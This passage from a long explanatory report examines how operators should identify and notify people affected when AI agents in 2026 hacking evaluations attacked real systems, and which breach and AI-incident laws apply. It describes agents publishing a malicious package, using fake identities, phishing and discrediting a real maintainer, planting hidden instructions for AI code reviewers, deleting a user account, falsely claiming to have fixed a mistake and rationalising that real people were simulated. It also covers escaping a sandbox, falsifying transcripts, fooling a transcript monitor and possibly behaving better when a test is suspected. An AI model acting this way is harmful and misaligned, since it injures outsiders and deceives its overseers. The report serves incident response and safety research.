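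The researchers edited the summary that replaces older material in a long run. Mythos 5 had been working from a summary it wrote earlier, which mistakenly called real people "personas" and described parts of the environment as a "sim". The researchers substituted neutral wording, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They tested nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and ran 25 replays of up to 50 turns with simulated tools at each level. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

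With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. Only adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made much difference, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

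This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence about a live host always stopped the original route. The different results may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic's sentence was in the latest tool output, before Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. The clarifications were in a summary at the start of as many as 50 further turns, when the attack was already well under way. This explanation would fit the momentum effect, although nobody has tested the two edits side by side.

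Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated, and listed 15 kinds they considered clearly invalid. The most common was that the maintainer's project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, but many human programmers have one. Another argument was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although the model was released in June 2026.

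All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. A model that was merely careless would presumably make some mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. However, the researchers compiled the list from answers they had read, and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easier to overlook.

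The study found that, as the replays went on, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic found a similar drift. The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but they observed the drift in different incidents.

Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

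Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared the same day and covers the run involving the maintainer and eight other runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of those eight runs and, in five, tried to plant instructions to sway an AI code reviewer. XenoSpectrum also reports that Anthropic rated the attack on the maintainer about as serious as the PyPI incident, though Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first.

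Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Mythos 5's false claim to have fixed an accidental mistake supports that description, whatever the model believed about the maintainer.

### Why the reasoning leaned one way

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they lacked details of how the developers trained the models.

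Anthropic does have those details, and its September assessment gives the idea only limited support. Anthropic searched records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the attempts it measured. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4 per cent early in this stage to 2.0 per cent late in it, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding the habit. The most common form was reasoning that the tests wouldn't check something, which accounted for 42 per cent of Mythos 5's flagged attempts. Arguing that the situation wasn't real accounted for only 0.5 per cent.

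Mythos 5 could still have picked up the tendency at an earlier stage, or a general habit of excusing shortcuts could lead it to talk about simulations when the task is a hacking exercise. Anthropic found that more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning but could not identify a root cause.

### Do affected parties need to know why?

Affected parties mainly need to know what the agent did, so notifying them takes priority over studying its motives. AISI's study of motives came out almost three months after the incident, and no operator should delay a notice that long to finish one. Some fixes also work regardless of the motive. For example, Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

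But the people affected may reasonably ask whether the agent will do it again, and that depends partly on why it acted. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so an investigator looking only at effects would rate those two equally safe.

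When Opus 5.5 held back, it mainly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mainly wrote about practical obstacles. A more capable model might overcome those obstacles, and OpenAI's later models did deliver malicious code. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so far more often. These stated reasons come from the chain of thought, so they are as open to doubt as any other stated reasons. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated.

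Opus 5.5's good record is also uncertain because recent Claude models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at noticing tests. Anthropic is more inclined to attribute the improvement to its training. In AISI's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in at most 1 per cent of runs. In Anthropic's own simulated exercises, they took at least one severely harmful action in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. The two sets of exercises counted different things, and Anthropic's were designed to provoke bad behaviour. An operator can fairly tell an affected party that newer models did better in tests, but not how often they would do the same thing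 on a real network.

Motive also affects where an operator should look for other victims. If the models had attacked only because they thought everything was simulated, investigators could focus on simulated exercises that had accidentally gone online. The later findings point to runs in which the agent was stuck. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 had both lost their targets, and Opus 4.7 had failed to break into its target. In AISI's exercise, some prompts mistakenly forbade the route that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with those prompts. A search for unreachable targets, unsolvable tasks and failed attempts to quit would cover ordinary work as well as hacking exercises.

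Skipping transcripts in which the agent wrote that nothing was real would also be a mistake. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because it relied on the agent's written reasoning that no one was at risk. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. In the internal research model's case, by contrast, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had written about the harm, and it found nothing in the actions alone. A careful search would run the monitor with and without the reasoning and follow up anything flagged in either run.

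Motive also affects what an operator can truthfully write in a notice. The operator can say that the agent described the recipient's system as part of an exercise, because the transcript contains those words. If the operator says that the agent believed this, it repeats the claim that Anthropic had to withdraw. For the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, a notice saying that the agent had mistaken the company's system for a simulation would have been false, because the agent had called the system real and its users real people.

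## Who was affected, and how are they identified?

In July, Anthropic counted three organisations as affected by its capture-the-flag incidents, because Claude had broken into their systems. The same runs also involved the owners of 14 other machines, several hundred people with records in a database, the PyPI package registry, an email provider and about 9,000 targets that one agent scanned. An operator that lists only the break-ins will leave out most of the people who might want to be notified.

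Investigators start looking for each kind of affected party in a different place:

| Affected party | Example from 2026 | Where to start looking |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation the agent entered | The company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked | Addresses and domain names in tool calls |
| People whose data it held | That company's users | Database rows the agent read or changed |
| Owner of a credential | The person whose storage account OpenAI's agents used | The service that issued the credential |
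| Platform used as a route | PyPI, GitHub | Accounts the agent opened |
| Those who ran the agent's code | The 15 systems that installed Claude's package | Download logs and data the code sent back |
| People approached or impersonated | The open-source maintainers in the AISI case | Names and addresses in messages |
| People given false information | The Philadelphia police | Forms, posts and whoever read them |

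One party can belong in several rows. For example, the security company in the PyPI incident ran Claude's code, owned the leaked credentials and held the data in the database Claude entered.

Whoever lists the affected people needs the full transcripts, because redaction removes the names and addresses that identify them. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an arrangement for studying the AISI incident under which a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read unredacted transcripts and a larger group saw redacted ones. A similar split would suit tracing victims.

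### From a trace to a name

A stolen credential is often the easiest way to identify someone who was affected, because the service that issued it can look up the account it belongs to. In one campaign against software projects on GitHub, attackers stole tokens for publishing packages on PyPI. PyPI cancelled the tokens and emailed the projects' maintainers, even though the attackers did not seem to have used the tokens.

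Without the issuer's help, an investigator has to infer what a password opens from context, such as a web address next to it in the transcript. Trying the password would confirm this, but it would also be another unauthorised login. People also reuse passwords, so accounts other than the one the agent used may be at risk.

An internet address is less reliable. Public registries list the organisation that received each block of addresses. If a large company was affected, it may be listed there itself. For a small one, the registry usually lists a hosting company that rents addresses out. The hosting company may have since reassigned the address, so it also needs the exact time of the connection to identify the customer. It probably won't name its customer to a stranger, but it may agree to forward a message.

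A domain name is usually better evidence of who was affected than an address, and an organisation's name is the least reliable of the three. Opus 4.7 confused two companies with similar names, and an investigator who looked up the victim by name could make the same mistake and write to the wrong firm.

Download logs can show how often people downloaded a file without showing who they were. PyPI's public statistics, for example, include the country and the installation software for each download, but not the network address. Many companies also keep their own copies of PyPI packages, called mirrors, so one download might reach hundreds of machines or none.

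An incident can affect far too many people to notify individually. PyPI (2026) reported on an attack on LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting software to AI models, in which a malicious release stayed available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM averages about 1,700 installs a minute, and PyPI calculated that 40 to 50 per cent of them automatically fetched the newest version, so the malicious release was installed roughly 100,000 to 130,000 times. Some machines presumably installed it repeatedly, so the number of victims could be much lower. Because so many recipients are unknown, publishing the package's name and version is the only practical way to reach most of them.

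### The malicious package

Claude Mythos 5 opened a PyPI account with a disposable email address and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked working credentials, which Claude used to enter a security company's live database. The session timed out while Claude was preparing another malicious package.

In July, Anthropic identified one of the 15 systems as a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. It did not describe the other 14. By September, it believed all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes. This is plausible, because hardly anyone else would install a package nobody had heard of. It is also fairly reassuring, since a scanner shouldn't have anything valuable on it. But one of them exposed credentials for a live database, so the owners of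 the other 14 still need to check what theirs could reach.

The count of 15 machines may be too low. Anthropic has not explained how it counted, but it may have counted the machines that sent stolen data to the package's collection point. That method would miss any machine that ran the package but blocked outgoing traffic. On the other hand, one company could own several of the 15 machines. PyPI's internal access logs might help with both problems if they still exist.

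Investigators also need to search those logs for the right period. Anthropic first said the package was online for roughly an hour, then said about 90 minutes in its September account, and corrected this a day later to less than an hour. Searching from the first upload until some time after the removal would be safest, because mirrors can keep copies.

A company that Anthropic had missed could have searched its own logs if it had known which package to look for, but Anthropic's July disclosure did not name the package, as the security firm Corgea (2026) pointed out. Outsiders suspected one called "anthropickit". OSV's *MAL-2026-5755* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, gives its version number and file hash, but the package's link to Claude is unconfirmed. If the disclosure had included the real name and hash, any company could have checked for itself, and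 publishing them would have carried little risk once PyPI had removed the package. Anthropic gave indicators to PyPI, but PyPI can't search other companies' machines.

The parties in this incident can be sorted as follows:

| Party | Known | Suspected or unclear | What it needs to be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security company whose database Claude entered | Its scanner leaked credentials, and Claude used them | How much Claude read or changed | Which credentials leaked, when Claude used them, each query and what it returned |
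| People and customers in that database | Claude had access to the database | Whether it held their data, and whether Claude read it | Which of their records Claude read |
| Owners of the other 14 systems | The package ran on their machines | Whether all were isolated scanners, and whether anything leaked | Package name, file hashes, times and any data the machine sent out |
| PyPI | Claude opened an account and published three versions | Whether mirrors still hold copies | Account name, email address and file hashes |
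| Email provider | Claude opened an account under false pretences | Whether the account is still open | The address and when Claude used it |
| Owners of payment credentials | Claude tried to use credentials for payment services | Whose they were, and whether they were real | Which credentials Claude tried, and where it found them |

Anthropic probably can't identify the people in the database by itself. It can give the security company everything the database returned to Claude, but the company has to work out whose records they were. If the company held data on behalf of its customers, those customers may have to do the same for their own customers.

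The payment credentials are the least certain entry. Claude tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. In an excerpt Anthropic published, the checkout page shows Claude entering a standard test card number, which has no owner. If there were other credentials, Anthropic has not said whose they were.

### 433 users and a deleted account

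According to Anthropic's September account of the Opus 4.7 incident, the agent in the run that Anthropic studied most closely counted 433 users, downloaded all their email addresses, read other user data, deleted one user's account and retrieved users' chat histories. It lost access when the company's system stopped responding.

It's easy to contact somebody by email, but 433 accounts may not belong to 433 different people. Some people have two accounts, and other AI instances may have created accounts such as "ctf@example.com".

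The chat histories could make the number of people affected much larger, because users may have written about friends, colleagues or customers who have no account. Finding them would require somebody to read the chats, which would be a further intrusion. It seems better to tell the account holders that the agent retrieved their chats and let them decide whether to warn anyone else.

The company could easily miss the person whose account the agent deleted, because a list of users taken from the live database after the attack would not include them. In this run, the agent downloaded the email addresses before it deleted the account, so the transcript should contain the missing address. A backup from before the attack should have it too.

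The company also needs one combined list from all four runs in which the agent attacked it, because the agent may have taken different records in each. Anthropic describes the runs as largely similar, but a person whose data appears in only one of them is still affected. Anthropic has not said whether the agent caused the company's system to stop responding. If it did, users who couldn't log in were affected even if the agent never read their data.

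In the remaining two incidents, it is harder to say how many organisations were affected. Anthropic's internal research model downloaded files from an outside system and installed a script for controlling it remotely. Anthropic first reported that the model had entered several neighbouring systems, then corrected this on 10 September, saying the model had tried several but entered only one. A timeline on the same page still describes it breaking into neighbouring "hosts and their cloud accounts". An organisation that owns one of those neighbouring systems would need to be told directly which version applies to it.

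In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 found a password in a file, used it to gain administrator access, and gathered more credentials. Any of these might give access to someone else's system. Investigators should trace them even if the agent never used them, because the transcript may contain copies and the owners may not know that anyone has seen them.

### When people are the targets

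The 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted do not correspond to 19 victims, because a fake account may affect no one until the agent uses it, and one public comment can mislead everyone who reads it. The actions were spread unevenly across runs. Hyrax, a software company, reports that seven came from the run that targeted the open-source project. GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run, and the other eight Mythos 5 runs account for the remaining ten.

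A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists the agent's seven actions as they appear in AISI's technical report. The agent gathered information about the project's maintainers, hid its identity, tried to insert malicious code, twice planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants, set up an email service that needed no account, and sent targeted phishing messages. According to the comment, AISI rated this run the most severe.

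AISI assessed each of the 19 actions for its potential to cause real-world harm. Such a rating helps an operator decide what to deal with first, but it is a poor guide to whom to notify. For example, reading a maintainer's public pages has little potential for harm on its own, but the maintainer would probably still want to know that an agent had done so to deceive them.

The maintainers were fairly easy to identify because the agent had written to them. AISI's diagram of the run, as described by Willison, includes five file transfers and emails to both maintainers from invented people. The transcript shows what the agent sent, but the file-transfer service is more likely to have a record of whether anyone opened the files. The maintainers also need the invented names so they can recognise any other messages from the agent.

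Other people became involved without the agent choosing them. SC Media identifies the GitHub user who publicly warned about the malicious code as 24-year-old Sinan Can Demir. The agent tried to discredit him by using a second fake account to claim it had reviewed the code and found no malware. Demir later said he thought he had caught a human hacker, and according to Hyrax, AISI contacted him afterwards to explain. Somebody in his position needs to know that the person who publicly contradicted him did not exist, and other people who read the exchange may need to know that too.

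A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious also ran it in a sandbox, and the agent briefly had access to that sandbox. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, which may well be right, because the sandbox was isolated. But the agent still got into a stranger's computing environment, so its owner is an affected party even if nothing was damaged. An operator that notified only people who were harmed would leave this person out.

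Published accounts describe the identities in the AISI case as invented, so there may be no real people behind them to notify. Each identity is still worth checking, because an invented name or profile can match a real developer's. OpenAI's agents did use real people's accounts. The owner of the storage account could have appeared responsible for a collection of stolen credentials, and may need a written statement that an AI agent put the files there, in case a company or the police ask.

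People affected by hidden instructions are the hardest to identify because nobody can list everyone whose coding assistant might have read them. GitHub may have records of visits by signed-in users, but an assistant can often read a public page without signing in. A public note on the project's page would probably reach more of these people than a search of the logs. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, AISI had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. Operators therefore have little precedent for deciding how widely to look.

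### Do scans and failed attempts count?

After its practice target shut down, Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 other systems, tried to enter several, and got into one. Anthropic reported that it had notified all affected parties, but did not say whether these included the owners of systems the model had only scanned or had failed to enter. Legal duties to notify depend on how each law defines a breach, but the operator also has to decide whom it owes an explanation.

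The argument against notifying everyone is mostly practical. Strangers scan public addresses all the time, and the owner usually has nothing to repair. If it took 20 minutes to find and write to each owner, 9,000 notices would take 3,000 hours, which staff could spend helping the company that the agent did enter. Many recipients would mistake the notice for a scam, and others might learn to ignore the operator's warnings.

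On the other hand, the operator may know something useful that the owner doesn't. The research model broke into its victim partly by using credentials it found on an exposed page. If it saw similar pages on other systems, their owners would want to know before a criminal found the pages. Some owners may also have noticed the scan and spent hours investigating it. And this agent was looking for a system to break into, which is more worrying than a researcher's routine survey of the internet.

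Bulk notices would address much of the practical objection. According to Anthropic's September account, the agent scanned the block of addresses around its original target, so many of the 9,000 may belong to customers of one hosting company. The operator could send that company a list of addresses and times, and write individually only to owners of systems where the agent had found a weakness. The hosting company could decide which of its customers to tell. This would take far less than 3,000 hours.

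Attempted break-ins deserve more attention than scans because the operator can't always tell that they failed. An error message in a transcript suggests that a login failed, but a file the agent uploaded might run later without sending anything back. The owner can check the server's own records. Anthropic's correction about the neighbouring systems shows that even a careful operator can miscount successful break-ins. Anyone whose system an agent actively tried to enter should therefore get an individual notice, unless independent records already show that the attempt failed.

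A low threshold has precedents. PyPI warned maintainers even though nobody seemed to have used their stolen tokens, and AISI contacted affected parties although the most serious attempts had failed. Both groups were much smaller than 9,000, and most recipients had an obvious reason to care.

When the target is a person, even a failed attempt can affect them, if only by wasting their time, as it did the maintainer's. Someone who hasn't opened a phishing email has lost nothing yet, but could still open it.

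It would be reasonable to count a party as affected if the agent obtained something private from it, changed or used something that belonged to it, or took up someone's time by deceiving them. Any party the agent specifically tried to break into or deceive would also count until there was good evidence that nothing had happened. Most of the 9,000 scanned targets would not count. The operator should still keep the full list, because a later correction could show that the agent did more than scan some of them.

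## What does the law require, and of whom?

When an AI agent breaks into a company's database, the law may require the company to tell its users but require nothing of the agent's operator. Breach-notification laws generally put the duty on whoever holds the data or runs the affected service. Newer laws require AI developers to report some incidents, but to governments, and most of the incidents of 2026 seem to have fallen below the reporting threshold.

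### Who has to report a breach

Four sets of rules cover most of the ground in Europe and the United States:

| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33 (EU and UK) | Organisation that controls the data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | Data-protection regulator |
| GDPR Article 34 (EU and UK) | Organisation that controls the data | Breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people concerned |
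| California Civil Code 1798.82 | Business that owns or licenses the data | An unauthorised person acquired certain kinds of personal information | 30 days from discovery or notification | The California residents concerned |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Public company | Cyber incident that it judges material | Four business days from that judgement | Investors, through a public filing |
| NIS2 Article 23 (EU) | Essential or important service | Significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report, then a month for a final one | National authority or response team |

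The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it for them. A shop is the controller of its customer list, and a company that stores the list for the shop is a processor. Article 33 (reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*) requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the controller to tell the regulator. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that Articles 33 and 34 create three levels of risk. At the lowest level the controller only has to document the breach, at the next it must notify the regulator, and at the highest it must also tell the people whose data was involved.

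Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. Under the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the report goes to the Information Commissioner. A controller may supply the details in phases, so it can report a breach before it has finished reconstructing what happened.

California's law covers a much shorter list of data. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, it applies to a person's name combined with a sensitive item, such as a social security number or medical information, and to a username or email address with its password. A business can take longer than 30 days to notify people if the police need it to wait, or if it has to establish the scope of the breach and restore its systems. A business that maintains data for somebody else must tell the owner about a breach immediately. Data Protection Report (2025)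 notes that the owner's 30 days start with that notice.

The other two rules have different purposes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, wants investors to hear about incidents that could affect a company's value. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the four days start when the company decides the incident is material, which may be well after the company discovers it. LexBlog reports that banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to abolish the requirement.

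NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services, including energy, health and cloud computing, and each member state applies it through its own laws. Providers must tell their customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents that are likely to affect the service. An incident is significant if it could severely disrupt the service, cause the provider heavy losses or do considerable damage to other people.

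### The gap between the operator and the data holder

None of these rules fits an operator whose agent has broken into somebody else's system. The operator never decided how the victim would use its customers' data, so it is not the controller of that data under the GDPR. California's law applies to businesses that own or license the data, and the operator does neither. The SEC's definition of an incident covers threats to the public company's own systems and information, and NIS2 covers disruption to the provider's own service.

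The duties therefore fall on the victim, which may not know that anything happened. California's 30-day deadline runs from "discovery or notification", and the GDPR's 72-hour deadline runs from when the victim becomes aware of the breach. If the victim noticed nothing, both periods may start only when the operator contacts it.

An operator can therefore delay for months without causing anyone to miss a deadline. Anthropic wrote to the three organisations it knew about on 27 July. A company that learned of the break-in from that letter the same day would have had until 26 August to notify Californians. If Anthropic had waited until 27 October, the company would have had until 26 November, and its users would have gone three more months without knowing that a stranger had their data.

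The GDPR also requires reasonable security, so a regulator could still ask a victim company why it failed to notice an intruder. But that puts more pressure on the victim and none on the operator.

One possible exception is California's duty to tell the owner of the information immediately, though a court would probably find the argument for applying it strained. An operator's transcripts may contain copies of the records its agent took. The operator then maintains personal information that it doesn't own, and an unauthorised person has acquired that information, so the duty could apply if read literally. But the law defines a breach as the unauthorised acquisition of information maintained by the business itself, and only the victim was maintaining the records when the agent took them.

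Article 14 of the GDPR is a more promising basis for a duty to notify, although it isn't about breaches. It requires a controller that gets someone's personal data from another source to tell that person, normally within a month. An operator that decides to keep and study transcripts containing other people's data is probably a controller of those copies. It wouldn't have to notify individuals if doing so were impossible or took disproportionate effort, and an American operator might argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. AISI, as a British public body, would find that harder to argue if the open-source maintainers asked what its agents had collected about them.

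The gap is narrower when the agent was working with the data holder's permission. If a hospital hires a company to run an agent on its patient records and the agent leaks them, the company is a processor and has to tell the hospital. An operator also has the ordinary duties when its agent exposes data the operator itself holds. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI would have had to notify people about any personal data the agents exposed there.

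California's law exempts personal information that an "employee or agent" of a business acquires in good faith for the business's purposes. This wouldn't excuse an AI agent's intrusion, because "agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and the exemption covers only agents of the business that holds the data.

### Laws on AI incidents

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted incident-reporting laws for the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, and for the largest general-purpose models. The main rules are:

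| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
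| AI Act Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases | National market-surveillance authority | Originally 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duty to report falls on this developer even if another organisation is running the model. AISI was the operator in its own incident, so it had no duty under SB 53, and a small company using a commercial agent wouldn't have one either. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell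 an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A critical safety incident can be any of four things. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth requires no harm. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

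Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the Hugging Face intrusion met this definition soon after OpenAI disclosed it. The intrusion had injured nobody, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but noted that public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exclusion for evaluations arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to elicit an attack on a real company. They considered the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet.

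KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, which excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later found make the case for deception stronger than it looked in July. Whether the catastrophic risk condition was met is still a matter of judgement. The agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control, and the law mentions both as routes to catastrophe. But the damage was far below a billion dollars, so California's conclusion is defensible.

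If the intrusion had qualified, OpenAI's deadline in California would have been 4 August, 15 days after it linked the attack to its own agents. If New York's rule had also been in force, the deadline there would have been 23 July. OpenAI announced the incident publicly before either date, so the lack of a legal duty made little practical difference.

Anthropic's capture-the-flag incidents and the AISI case fit the definition even less well. The agents in the AISI case deceived mainly a maintainer and other outsiders, whereas the law covers deception against the developer.

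The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline won't lead to many more incident reports. The bill allows penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it gives victims no right to sue. The state could still make the system more useful through regulations, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write them.

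The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider in that it includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that copied Europeans' private records might cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

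Article 73 would still not have applied to the incidents of 2026, because none involved a high-risk system already on the European market. Its start date is also uncertain, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for most of them.

Article 55, which covers the largest general-purpose models, is more relevant. A voluntary code of practice supplements it with deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to property or fundamental rights. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is hard to classify a test that the developer meant to keep in a sandbox but that accidentally reached the internet. The developer would have a weaker claim to the exemption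 if the model was already on sale during the test.

None of these laws requires the developer to tell the victim. In California, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the state may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the reporting section on Counsel Stack. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary. New York will do something similar from 2028, under *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026).

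Both states must accept reports from the public, so victims can file their own. This helps only victims that have noticed the intrusion and suspect an AI model was involved. California also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or some colleagues. Warning the victim directly is not among the disclosures listed.

Nobody can tell how many incidents have gone unreported under these rules. Mission Local mentions an early September Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not previously disclosed. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

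There are reasonable arguments for a high threshold. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, and an agency that received thousands of minor reports might overlook the important ones. Arnold and Llerena reply that the existing reports require little more than a date and a short description, so covering more kinds of incidents would add little work for developers. They propose basing reporting on what officials could learn from an incident, and letting governments warn companies that might be vulnerable. This last proposal would help victims most, but the government would still decide whether to tell them.

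OpenAI has also called for a stronger law. It wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that description well, but a developer could monitor for such conduct without telling the third party about it. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

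### The company database

The intrusion by Claude Opus 4.7 shows how these rules work together. The public doesn't know which company was affected or where it operates. Suppose it received and read Anthropic's letter at noon on Monday 27 July 2026. Its deadlines, and the one that Anthropic would have had under SB 53, would be:

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
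| NIS2 early warning | Company | Noon, 28 July | The company is a covered service in the EU and the incident is significant |
| GDPR report to the regulator | Company | Noon, 30 July | The GDPR covers the company and the breach could put people at risk |
| SEC filing | Company | 6 August | The company is public and judges the incident material on 31 July |
| SB 53 report | Anthropic | 8 August | The intrusion is a critical safety incident, which is unlikely |
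| California notice to residents | Company | 26 August | The agent acquired one of the listed kinds of data |

Anthropic's deadline runs from 24 July, when it found the incident. The company's deadlines depend on whether it received the letter. If it was the one organisation Anthropic had not yet reached when Anthropic disclosed the incident publicly, its deadlines probably hadn't started.

The agent took all 433 users' email addresses, retrieved chat histories and deleted one user's account. California's breach notification law covers an email address only if the agent also obtained the password or security answer. The law also covers medical information, which might include chats in which a named user discussed an illness. The deletion alone would not require notice, because the law applies to data that somebody acquires. Even if every user lived in California and had a right to notice,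 the company wouldn't have to send the Attorney General a copy, because that duty applies only when more than 500 residents must be notified.

The GDPR covers any personal data and treats unlawful destruction as a breach, so the email addresses, the chats and the deleted account would all count. If the chats were sensitive enough to put people at high risk, the company would have to tell those users as well as the regulator. A user in France might therefore have a right to hear about an intrusion when a user in California had no such right.

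Anthropic's revised account also complicates the deadlines for the affected company. Suppose the company had concluded in July that the agent did nothing serious, and first learned about the bulk download and the deletion on 9 September. It would need to reconsider its duties immediately. It could argue that the GDPR's 72 hours ran from then to 12 September, and California's 30 days to 9 October. A regulator might reply that the company had known about the intrusion since July and should have checked its own database. An operator can avoid putting a victim in this position by saying which parts of its first account are uncertain.

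### The false police tip

Claude took no personal data when it sent its invented tip to the Philadelphia murder site, so neither Anthropic nor the police had a data breach to report. The SEC's rule and NIS2 don't apply to a US city police department.

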